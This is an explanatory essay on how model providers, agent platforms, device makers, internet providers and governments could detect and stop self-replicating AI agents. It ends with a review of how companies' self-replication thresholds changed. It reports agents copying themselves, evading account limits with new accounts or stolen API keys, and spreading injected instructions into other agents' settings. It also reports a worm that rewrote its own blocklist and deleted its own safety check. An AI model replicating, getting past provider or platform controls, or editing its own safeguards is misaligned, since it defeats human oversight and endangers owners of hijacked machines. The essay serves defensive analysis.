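Every copy of an API-based replicator has to keep sending requests to its model provider, so the provider can stop the copies without finding the machines they run on. But the agent may be able to switch to another provider or an open-weight model. Instructions that spread by message are harder for a provider to stop, because the agents that pass them on belong to ordinary customers. The agent platform, the software that runs the agents and controls their tools, is better placed to stop these instructions.

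### What a provider can see

An API-based replicator has very little to move because it copies only its harness and instructions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that plain text files shape how an OpenClaw agent behaves, with nothing to compile or deploy. Copying these files to another computer with OpenClaw installed is enough to copy the agent.

But the files do nothing until a model reads them, so the provider receives a request at every step of the agent's work. OpenClaw also wakes its agents roughly every 30 minutes, so even an idle copy would contact the provider about 48 times a day. Each request gives the provider another chance to stop the agent, while a developer guarding its weights may get only one chance to stop them from leaving.

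Suppose an agent needs 300 requests to make a copy, and the provider's filter has a 1% chance of recognising each one as part of an attempt to replicate. If these chances were independent, the filter would catch 95% of attempts. One agent's requests tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. False alarms add up in the same way. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would flag 26% of customers who send 300 of them. A provider would therefore do better to respond to a flag by examining the account than by closing it.

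Even close inspection may not reveal whether an agent is authorised, because a business running ten OpenClaw agents produces much the same traffic as ten unauthorised copies. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, the blogger eggsyntax warns that it may become very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

### Keys, accounts and limits

Customers reach a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. If all of a replicator's copies use one key, the provider can revoke it and cut them off at once, whatever country they run in. Defenders against the Code-Red worm, by contrast, had to blacklist infected machines one at a time.

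Limiting how many requests an account can send also works surprisingly well when the replicas share that account. In the earlier example, each replica made 0.4 new ones a day and lasted 10 days, so one replica grew to about 8,000 in a month. Suppose the account's limit allows only enough requests for one replica to work at that rate. The replicas have to share those requests, so together they make 0.4 new ones a day, however many there are. Since each lasts 10 days, the population levels off at about four.

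A replicator can get around this limit by opening more accounts. The provider can make that harder by checking customers' identities and by linking accounts that share a payment card, a network address or near-identical instructions. It can then apply one limit to all the linked accounts and revoke their keys together.

The case for these measures still rests on argument, since none has been measured succeeding against a replicating agent. The closest evidence comes from RepliBench, where every model tested in 2025 failed a simulated identity check, but models have improved a great deal since then.

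An agent also doesn't have to open an account if it can find somebody else's API key. Keys can leak, just as Hugging Face users' login details did before the July incident. Identity checks don't prevent this because the victim has already passed them, and each stolen key gives the agent another allowance of requests. A sudden change in how a customer uses an account may reveal the theft. But revoking the key also stops whatever the customer was running, so a provider has some reason to ask the customer first.

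### Switching to another model

eggsyntax considers refusal by providers only a partial solution, because an agent can switch to a different model from a different company. Ordinary users already have plenty of choice. According to *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of spread between OpenClaw agents, models from four developers consistently ranked among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. If only one provider revokes a replicator's key, it may gain no more time than the agent needs to find another.

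In a March 2026 reply to readers, eggsyntax put the chance that personality self-replicators would cause serious harm that year at below 20%, excluding scams started by people. A major reason was that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so only a few companies sold access to capable enough models, and they could intervene. Air and colleagues' chain of copies, reported in May, and Guan and colleagues' worm, reported in June, have weakened that reason because both ran on open-weight models. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* notes that commercial platforms' refusals, content filters and rate limits do not protect against the worm.

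If the agent falls back on an open-weight model and runs the model itself, however, it becomes a weight-based replicator, with far more data to move and fewer machines to choose from. It could instead pay a company to host the model, but that company is another provider that can refuse to serve it.

Money may limit these agents more than access does. One reader of the essay doubted that agents could earn enough from cryptocurrency scams to pay for the best models. Another reader separately suggested that a replicator could divide its money among many copies. With enough to buy 500 million tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers charge), it could fund 100 copies with 5 million tokens each, and a thief who emptied one copy's wallet would leave the other 99 running. Each copy would still have to earn something before its tokens ran out. eggsyntax notes that many attempts to make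 agents fund themselves fail, though some succeed.

The same reader argued that a crackdown that doesn't remove every replicator could be worse than none, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave the resistant bacteria behind. eggsyntax agreed, but only for a population that already varies and mutates. The comparison seems to support a narrower conclusion, that agents on open-weight models would survive a crackdown by providers and might then have more money and machines available to them. Since those agents would survive without a crackdown too, and a crackdown would prevent the harm that the other agents do, this is a better argument for providers acting together than for waiting.

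A former AISI employee commented that RepliBench had already separated the theft of weights from the other skills that replication requires. AISI had analysed copying without weights internally, but the commenter had failed to persuade colleagues to publish much about it. eggsyntax credited RepliBench with first describing the threat, which it labelled "API only". Because RepliBench separates these skills, a developer can use its scores for obtaining resources and staying online to assess agents that spread without copying their weights.

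There is one real case of a provider suppressing something similar. In 2025, conversations with a particular kind of "awakened" character in GPT-4o persuaded some users to spread prompts that brought out such characters. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, an essay from April 2026, OpenAI responded by training its models not to support these characters, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat interface. The essay attributes the result to three conditions: OpenAI controlled the weights and hardware, it was willing to train against the characters, and other developers did not offer them a refuge. People did the copying, so the spread was slower and more visible than it would be if an agent copied itself.

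The essay also reports an attempt to move one such character to other models, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and access to fine-tuning. In 50 comparisons, the original picked out its own answers from those of a copy on Meta's Llama 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. But when the alternative was ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt, the original chose correctly only 22% of the time. A good imitation could evidently fool it, so the test is a poor measure of how faithful the copies were.

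### Instructions that spread by message

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi were the first to demonstrate a worm made of text, in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024). As Takashita describes it, a self-replicating prompt spread across agents through a retrieval store, a collection of saved text that a model searches before it answers. An instruction saved in this kind of shared memory can reach an agent long after the original message arrived.

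*AgentWorm* tested a more persistent version on OpenClaw by infecting one agent and watching whether it could infect another. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent wrote the instruction into its own settings file, ran the attached command after a restart and later passed the instruction on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The infected agent could try up to three times, which raised the success rate against Kimi-K2.5 from 22% on the first attempt to 40%.

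The underlying weakness is that the model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text. The agents in these trials misjudged who was giving them orders more than they ignored their safety training.

How far the instruction travelled depended on how it was delivered. In chains of up to five steps, it went an average of 4.8 steps as a skill (an add-on package for an agent), 4.1 as a web page and 3.0 as a direct message. Each model reworded the direct message before passing it on, and an order from a coordinator gradually became a suggestion from a peer. Rewording makes the message harder to block by matching its text but also weakens it. Skills and web pages keep their wording, but a defender may be able to remove them at the source. Removing them would not clean agents that already have the instruction in their settings.

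In all 90 trials that tested whether agents would remove the instruction themselves, it was still there after five restarts, so an infection lasts until a person or a separate program finds it.

*AgentWorm* also projects what would happen among 40,000 agents if each contacted five others per cycle. Even if defenders cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. The equations behind the projection imply that spread dies out only if:

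contacts × success rate < *c* / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the share of infected agents that defenders clean per cycle. With five contacts, the success rate must be below 20% if defenders clean half of the infected agents each cycle, and below about 1% if they clean only 5%. Reducing contacts helps just as much as reducing the success rate, which a platform could do by limiting how many other agents each one may message.

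The projection probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the test channels contained no human conversation, which might distract an agent or expose the attack. But it understates the danger in another, because it uses the rate at which all three steps succeeded, and an agent can pass on the instruction without running the command. Kimi-K2.5 completed all three steps in 40% of trials and passed on the instruction in 55%.

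### Which defences stopped the spread

Owners can add safety rules to an agent's instructions. The researchers tested three sets of rules taken from the OpenClaw community, using four of the five models. Without extra rules, 65% of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside text as data, not instructions, reduced it to 53%. Rules that forbade changes to the settings file reduced it to 37%, still far above the 20% needed in the example.

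Controls outside the model worked better, but one of them gave a misleading result:

| Control | Instruction saved | Command ran | Instruction passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands may run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting commands prevented the immediate damage but barely reduced the spread. An owner who saw that no harmful command had run might think the agent was safe while it kept infecting others. The sandbox worked because it discarded any change to the settings file when the session ended. It would presumably discard useful changes too, and might not stop an instruction that spreads to other agents within a single session.

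Hardly anyone seems to use these controls. Among 82 valid OpenClaw configuration files that researchers found on the code-sharing site GitHub, three limited commands and none turned on the sandbox. About 62% required a login to contact the agent, which doesn't help when the message comes through a channel that the agent already trusts. Public files may not be typical, since a company with careful security is less likely to publish its settings. Inconvenience is a plausible reason for the low use. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to an older version. *AgentWorm* recommends turning the sandbox on by default, so that owners have to choose to turn it off.

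A different framework, Hermes Agent, scans new skills for suspicious patterns. The scanner blocked the original attack every time, but the researchers' adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw. Scanning makes an attack harder, but it can't replace a control that works regardless of what the text contains.

### Separating text from commands, and narrowing permissions

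A platform could label text as coming from the owner or from outside, and enforce the distinction in software instead of relying on the model to track it. *AgentWorm* proposes dividing the model's input into protected and untrusted zones but does not test the idea. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, attaches permissions to pieces of data and checks them whenever the agent uses a tool. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, sets permissions for each tool and only narrows them unless someone approves a change. Takashita describes both systems but does not test either against a replicating agent.

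Permissions that can only narrow are well suited to controlling replication. If a new agent can never have more access than its creator, an agent can't gain access by copying itself. A platform could also let an agent create helpers but prevent those helpers from creating more, which would stop replication after one generation.

But removing a tool from an agent's list may not remove the ability. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its 143 tools and sort them by ten kinds of effect. Five of the ten effects were still available when every tool meant for them was removed but a shell (a tool that runs general commands) remained. The shell could not start another agent because it lacked the necessary credential. The list covers one session and relies on the agent's own reading of its tools, but it suggests that withholding credentials is more reliable than hiding tools. The shell could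 also read secrets stored in the agent's environment. If these included a key for a model provider, an agent might be able to start a copy without the platform's permission, so the key needs to be kept out of its reach.

A limit on replication does little if the agent can edit it. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that Guan and colleagues' worm found a list of blocked network addresses in its own source code and rewrote it without being told to.

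### A register of replicas

Identity systems for agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, can already establish that an agent exists and that somebody has given it technical access. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that this is not enough, because such systems don't show who is legally responsible for the agent or what that person allowed it to do.

A proposal published in November 2026 would require an agent to register each replica when creating it. The replica would be listed under its parent and be traceable to a responsible person or company. Before any copying, software would check a policy that states whether the agent may replicate, for what purpose, how many replicas it may make, how many generations may follow and which models and hosts the replicas may use. Each replica would get a credential with no more authority than its parent's. Revoking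 the top agent's authority would also revoke that of all its descendants.

The limit on generations is essential. If each agent may make three replicas and replication must stop after four generations, the first agent can have at most 120 descendants (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Without the limit on generations, the population could triple every generation. A cap on the total would be simpler, and it contained every run in Takashita's simulations.

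Blycha and colleagues would also bar an agent from approving unusual requests from its own replicas, since that would leave the decision with the group under supervision. If the replicas sent more requests than the responsible person could review, the system would reduce what the replicas may do or suspend further copying. This is sensible because a growing population of agents could otherwise wear down the one person meant to control it.

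The scheme is only a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it among the open questions. It would give a defender a direct way to find out whether a copy has an owner who knows about it, but only for agents whose platforms take part. A replica made outside the register could still run, although banks, airlines and other businesses in the scheme would refuse to deal with it. For an API-based replicator, the most important participant would be its model provider. If every provider of capable models served only registered agents, an unregistered copy would need a stolen credential or an open-weight model. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design would not prevent an open-weight model from replicating on hardware outside the scheme.

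## Can anyone stop copies running on outside computers?

Once copies are running on outside computers, no single party can stop them all. A cloud company can switch off a server that an agent rents, but it has no power over a hijacked television box. The internet provider could disconnect the box, but usually doesn't know it has been hijacked. Defenders have stopped or slowed several large worms, though many machines often stayed infected for years. Some of their methods worked only because every copy of the worm behaved the same way.

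### Who can see a replica, and who can refuse it

| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse | Replicators it never meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud and GPU rental firms | Accounts, payments, chip use, traffic volume | New accounts and any machine they host | Those on home devices or companies' own servers |
| Sites that host model weights | Which account or internet address downloads a model | Downloads | Those that carry their weights or call a provider's model |
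| Payment services | Payer, payee and amount | Payments and accounts | Those that live entirely on stolen machines |
| Network operators | Volume, timing and destination of traffic | A customer's connection | Those that stay inside one local network |
| Device makers | Often nothing after the sale | Weak factory settings | Those on rented servers or other makers' devices |
| Owners of infected machines | A slow machine or an unfamiliar program | Everything, by unplugging it | Those on servers that the agent rents itself |

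Firms that rent out graphics chips (GPUs) have the most direct control. Air and colleagues ran their chain of copies across four countries on machines from three such firms. Each firm could have switched off its own machines within minutes, but would have had little reason to, because these firms expect customers to run language models on their chips.

A rental firm can learn more by checking who its customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. This was still a proposal at the end of 2025. The department also wanted providers to report foreign customers who train very large AI models, but President Trump revoked the order behind that part in January 2025. Even if finalized, the identity check would not cover American customers or most cloud providers based outside the US.

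Customer checks also don't help with stolen machines. The rental firm might still notice that a server's graphics chip, idle for months, has started running day and night. It can then ask the customer, and most would be glad to know.

Payment services can stop a replica that rents its computer. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, the chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B costs $24 to $48 a day to rent, so a thousand such replicas would cost up to $48,000 a day. An agent would struggle to earn that much without using a bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange, and any of these could freeze its account.

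Payment checks would hardly affect a replicator on household devices, because it pays no rent and needs almost no money. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic suggests that such a replicator could earn money by selling its model's output on a freelancing site, but it would not earn much. volny.centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate for a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up of television boxes. The fleet could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. Renting 40 H100s costs roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day, or two to three cents a day for each copy.

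Sites that host model weights can refuse downloads, but they can't stop replicas from copying the weights directly between machines. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 chose to download the weights more often than any other agent, without anyone suggesting it. The sites may be more useful for tracing an outbreak than for stopping it. If hundreds of unrelated home connections began downloading the same model, the site's records could help defenders find the replicas.

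Owners have complete authority over their machines but may never check what is running on them. A company can list the programs running on its servers, but few people would know how to do this on a television box. Millions of such boxes pass on other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge, according to a report by the security journalist Brian Krebs cited by volny.centrum.cz.

### Security duties for connected devices

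Device makers can prevent many infections before sale. Some of the cheap boxes that Kimwolf exploited shipped with a debugging port open, so others could connect with hardly any check, volny.centrum.cz reports. Standard Android keeps this port closed until the owner turns it on.

Since April 2024, British law has banned the sale of consumer devices that share a default password. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply updates, although they may choose a short period. The password ban removes the weakness that Mirai relied on, but may not help with a port that requires no password.

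The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers to report weaknesses in their products that attackers are exploiting. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and include secure factory settings and free security updates, normally for at least five years. Anthropic also recommends automatic updates and longer support, according to TechRadar.

These rules will take a long time to reduce the number of vulnerable devices. The main EU duties generally won't apply to a box sold before December 2027, and people may keep such a box for years. Regulators also have to find someone responsible for an unbranded product that sells for $55 on an online marketplace. Even so, this check has an advantage over most of the others, because a device with secure settings resists a replicator even when no one is monitoring it.

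### What gives a replica away

Air and colleagues list four signs of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips, new inference processes and network scanning. TechRadar reports two signs from Anthropic: multi-gigabyte model files arriving on newly infected devices, and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

Each of these signs also has ordinary causes. Games and backups can take up many gigabytes, companies that work with AI often start inference processes, and security teams scan their own networks. A video call can connect two machines that have never exchanged data before. The signs mean more in combination. If a server receives a scan, then a login from an unfamiliar machine, then 119 gigabytes of data, and begins running a language model within the hour, a defender has good reason to disconnect it. But only someone who can monitor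 both the server and its network sees the whole sequence. An internet provider mostly sees how much traffic there is and where it goes.

A large transfer could well expose a 119-gigabyte model on a monitored company network, but it is a much weaker clue when a small model is split across household devices. Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 television boxes. If each parameter takes half a byte, that model is about 13 gigabytes, or less than 0.9 gigabytes per box. Television boxes normally download video, and half an hour of it in high definition is larger than that.

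The uploads would be easier to notice. A television box normally receives a lot of data and sends little, but to make one new copy, the infected boxes must send a combined 13 gigabytes. The boxes that share a model must also keep exchanging data for as long as it runs. Few homes have 15 boxes, so much of this traffic would pass between households, where internet providers could look for it. The providers would still have to distinguish it from the traffic of boxes that already relay other people's data.

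Splitting the model also makes it very slow. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly a thousand words an hour. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis.

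### Stealth against speed

Anthropic argues that a replicator faces a tradeoff between spreading quickly and staying hidden, which helps defenders. Sending 13 gigabytes in an hour takes 3.6 megabytes per second, more than many home connections can upload. Over ten days, the same transfer needs only 15 kilobytes per second and would be very hard to notice. But a replicator that needs ten days for each copy has to survive longer than that to replace itself.

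How much this helps depends on how soon someone detects the intrusion. The median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite comes from the security firm Mandiant's 2024 report. In its 2025 report, Mandiant gave a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when organisations found the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outsider told them.

On weak hardware, 11 days may not be long enough for much copying. According to volny.centrum.cz, the smaller model in Anthropic's study took 28 to 51 hours to get inference running, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. In 11 days, the smaller model could therefore do this five to nine times in a row, and the larger model only one to three times. If the population doubled each time, one replica would become 32 to 512 with the smaller model and two to eight with the larger. Actual growth would be slower because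 these totals leave out the time needed to find and break into new devices.

Later copies might be quicker, however. When the smaller model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The trade-off that Anthropic describes also helps only when somebody is monitoring the device, and defenders can't assume that anyone will find an infected home device in 11 days. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called in investigators, whereas a television box has no security team and could stay infected until its owner throws it away.

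### What stopped Conficker, WannaCry and Mirai

Three of the best-known computer worm outbreaks show how much defenders can do when they don't control the infected machines.

| Worm | What slowed or stopped it | Who acted | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conficker (2008) | A Windows patch, and control of the web addresses it used for instructions | A working group of software companies, domain registries and researchers | About a million machines after six years |
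| Mirai (2016) | Cleaning and disconnecting devices, and arrests | Internet providers, researchers and the FBI | About 100,000 devices in early 2017, down from 600,000 |
| WannaCry (2017) | A switch in its own code, and Windows patches | One researcher, then Microsoft and many organisations | Signals from over 600,000 internet addresses in one week of December 2018 |

The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable, because one machine can use several internet addresses over a week and several machines can share a single address.

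The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each copy worked out a list of 250 web addresses where its creators might have left instructions. The Conficker Working Group calculated the same lists in advance and registered the addresses first. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help block them.

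This largely kept Conficker's creators from using their botnet but did not clean the infected computers. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found about a million machines still infected six years later. National campaigns to help owners remove malware had made no visible difference to the clean-up.

Blocking instructions would work against an agent that depends on a central model, as in Anthropic's test with GLM-5.2, but would do little against replicas that run their own model and choose their own next steps. Guan and colleagues' worm is an intermediate case. Its copies on small devices rely on a captured machine with a graphics chip for reasoning, so disconnecting that machine would disable them unless they could reach another one. Defenders could therefore start with the machines that have graphics chips, which are fewer and more likely to have an owner who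 can be contacted.

**WannaCry** spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. It infected hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. On the day of the outbreak, the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, not knowing that this would stop the worm. Copies that could reach the address stopped spreading, but their machines stayed infected.

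An agent that can edit its own code might remove such a switch. Guan and colleagues built a safety check into their worm to confirm that each copy was running in the test environment. iTnews reports that a bug made this check fail on some older systems, so the copies there crashed. The parent worm found the file responsible, removed the failing check and tried again. It disabled the safeguard while repairing what looked like a fault, and nothing suggests that it was trying to escape.

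Patching would also be less effective against an adaptive agent than against WannaCry, which could not spread to a machine that had the right patch, because an agent can look for another weakness. In 15 week-long runs on a network of 33 machines, Guan and colleagues' worm gained high-level access to an average of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. It used many different weaknesses, so fixing any single one would probably have made little difference. But many of its attempts failed, and a network with fewer weaknesses would have given it fewer chances to recover from those failures. The researchers suggest using similar agents to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker exploits them.

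The **Mirai** worm took over cameras, routers and other household devices. In October 2016, its operators sent a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, making Amazon, Twitter and other large sites unreachable for many users. Michael Bailey, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*) that the worm already worked on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it for each new type of chip. An AI model could take over that work. Bailey expects this to change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack. He did not find Anthropic's demonstration compelling.

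Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it, although another infected device could soon reinfect it if the password hadn't been changed. An AI replica would have to either save several gigabytes of data to the device's storage, where they are easier to find, or download them again after every restart.

### Disconnecting infected customers

The best evidence for what internet providers can do comes from a trial of ways to remove the Mirai malware. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues followed 220 customers of one provider whose devices were infected. The provider put some of them in quarantine, which cut off most of their internet access and showed them instructions for cleaning their devices. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined infections were gone. Customers who only received an email did no better than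 those who were told nothing.

Anthropic recommends a similar quarantine for AI worms. As TechRadar describes it, infected households could visit only approved websites, and trying to visit any other site would bring up clean-up instructions. This seems promising because it would give owners a reason to act, and the lack of one was the main problem with the Conficker campaigns. It would also disable many replicas immediately. A model split across several homes stops working when its parts can't reach one another, and an API-based replicator can no longer call its provider.

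Victims of the Mirai malware could keep it out by restarting the device and changing its password, but a self-replicating agent might return through a weakness that the owner can't fix. The internet provider would then have to keep the device offline until the manufacturer releases an update, which may never happen for a cheap device.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose a provider serves 10 million homes, 2,000 of which contain a replica. If its detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags one healthy home in a thousand, it will quarantine 1,800 infected homes and about 10,000 healthy ones. Only 15% of the quarantined homes would contain a replica. A provider could reduce the harm by blocking only the suspicious device or by keeping emergency calls and medical equipment connected, but it may not be able to tell the devices apart.

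Companies can isolate parts of their own networks more precisely. Against the worm, iTnews lists dividing the network into small segments and checking that every connection is authorised. Both measures still work when nobody recognises the worm. The article also mentions looking for traces the worm leaves behind, but these are specific to the prototype, and another worm might leave different ones.

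### Taking down replicas in several countries

If replicas have spread widely, defenders need to act in many places at about the same time, since any surviving replica can reinfect cleaned machines. In The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade's researchers describe this as a jurisdictional nightmare. Their agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, but a court order against a hosting company in Finland does nothing about a replica in India.

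Governments have remotely removed malware from private computers before. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a large criminal botnet. They used the servers to send infected computers an update set to remove the malware a few months later. US courts have also allowed the FBI to delete malware from private computers. In a case announced in January 2025, the FBI removed the PlugX malware from about 4,200 US computers, using a delete command built into the malware.

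Both operations relied on malware that obeyed commands from outside. The police could not send a delete command to replicas that accept no such commands. They would have to get into each machine some other way, or ask its owner, host or internet provider to act. A US warrant covers only machines in the United States, and breaking into computers elsewhere could be illegal or look like an attack. Governments could make takedowns faster by agreeing in advance whom to contact in each country, what evidence a hosting company needs and who may order a disconnection.

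A takedown should also have a realistic aim, such as removing most of an AI replicator's capability rather than every copy. The Conficker Working Group took away most of the botnet's usefulness while millions of machines were still infected. Shutting down the replicas on powerful servers could likewise remove most of a replicator's capability, even if thousands of television boxes stayed infected. All 133,000 copies in the Kimwolf-sized fleet would together have no more computing power than a few racks in a data centre. They could still flood websites with traffic, as Mirai did, because that takes internet connections and very little intelligence.

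### Global emergency measures

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic options governments could consider if an AI system had spread around the world and ordinary measures had failed.

**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion far above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a very large area. Covering much of the world would take many explosions. The damage would extend to hospitals, water supplies and communications. Some computers would probably survive, especially in shielded buildings. A government that saw a nuclear missile launched towards its territory might respond with its own weapons before anyone could explain.

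Governments could try to shut down the global internet by ordering operators to stop exchanging traffic, interfering with the systems that direct it, or cutting cables. This would isolate replicas from one another and stop new copies from travelling between networks. But a complete shutdown would be difficult, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. A shutdown would also disrupt banking, transport and medicine within hours, and defenders would lose their own communications.

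A shutdown also wouldn't delete any replicas. A replica on a single server could keep running as long as it had electricity, and one on television boxes could resume when the connection returned. Governments would have to use the time offline to find and clean infected machines, or the outbreak would start again. If even a few countries stayed connected, replicas there could keep spreading and later reinfect the rest.

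**Specialised AI to fight the rogue system.** One version would fill the available computers with simple self-copying programs, leaving the rogue AI fewer resources. Another would search for its copies and disable them. This would do less immediate damage than the other two options, but it would mean releasing a second self-replicating system. In 2003, on a much smaller scale, the Welchia worm removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed the missing patch, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. An AI version would need a dependable way to stop, but Guan and colleagues' worm accidentally removed one of its own safety checks.

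RAND concludes that the three available options might not work and could cause enormous harm. They all depend on cooperation between governments that may disagree about how serious the threat is. Fear of that harm could easily delay a decision until the AI had spread further, but acting too early could cause more harm than the AI would have done. None of the options would make sense against slow replicators on household devices. They would be worth considering only if an AI system threatened harm on a comparable scale and governments had no better way to stop it.

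Anthropic's researchers expect that some replicators may never disappear. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, they recommend making systems harder to infect while preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay". That world could resemble what happened with Conficker, whose remaining copies did little harm after its creators lost control of them. A surviving AI replica might be harder to ignore because it could still look for new weaknesses. Internet providers and hosting companies would then have to keep searching for replicas long after the emergency ended.

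## What became of the companies' own thresholds for self-replication?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model passed a test of early self-replication skills before stronger safeguards were ready. It weakened that promise in 2024 and dropped the rest in 2026. OpenAI also stopped treating self-replication as a possible reason to delay a release. Both companies made these changes while models were becoming much better at copying themselves.

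| Date | Policy | Status of self-replication | What reaching it required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Trigger for stronger safeguards | The safeguards, or a pause in training |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | One of the dangers behind a "checkpoint" | More testing and faster preparation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Research category | No set safeguards |
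| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold or checkpoint of its own | Nothing specific |

### Anthropic's first trigger

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stronger protections. Anthropic placed its then-current models at ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 by making catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or by showing early signs of self-replication, which Anthropic called "autonomous replication in the lab". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

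The replication rule was unusually exact. Anthropic would give the model tasks that each took a human expert 2 to 8 hours, and spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would repeat the tests every three months and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. Anthropic set the threshold low to leave a margin of safety.

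Training a model to refuse these tasks would not have kept it below the threshold. Anthropic counted whatever a model could do after further training for less than 1% of the original training cost, and it expected that someone could remove the refusals for less than that.

If a model reached the threshold too early, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could decide the test had been too cautious, but then had to write a new test and update the policy before resuming training. If the model had gone well past the threshold, Anthropic had to lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

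The ASL-3 safeguards, however, were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights and perhaps improving the model. They were not designed to contain a self-replicating model. The trigger served as an early warning, because Anthropic thought a model at this level was unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights.

Anthropic placed the more dangerous ability under ASL-4, for which it offered only an early guess. A model at that level could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, but a focused human effort could still stop it. Possible safeguards included outside audits and automatic detection of attempts to copy out the weights, with alarms that would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI introduced comparable monitoring in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

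### From trigger to checkpoint

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the trigger with what it called a checkpoint, the ability to complete a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software engineering tasks without help. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further, reconsider its list of thresholds and specify safeguards for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic also aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or to be close, which is a much weaker commitment than pausing until the standard is met.

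In the change log, Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that Anthropic had "downgraded" the threshold without explaining why. That is slightly unfair, since the change log does give a reason, but it states only Anthropic's conclusion and omits the analysis behind it.

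The reason is plausible, because Anthropic had never thought a model at this level could survive for long outside a laboratory. One of its five sample tasks was also an ordinary programming job, so a good coding assistant could have got part of the way to the threshold without being good at replication.

It is less clear why Anthropic didn't replace it with a higher threshold. In the 2024 policy, the company still described systems that could earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in large operations that would be hard to shut down. It called the checkpoint a step toward managing that risk but did not say which safeguards such a system would need. The 2023 guess about ASL-4 could have become a proper threshold, but no later change log records that it did.

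Anthropic had also changed its autonomy tests before it updated its policy. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, it disclosed that its latest tests had not used the tasks in the policy, and admitted that one could read the policy as requiring an update first (Anthropic, 2026). A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* who went back to the original wording still found it "a bit confusing". Anthropic believed that the new tests were better, and it had always described the original tasks as placeholders. But outsiders could no longer compare a model's results with the tasks in the published policy.

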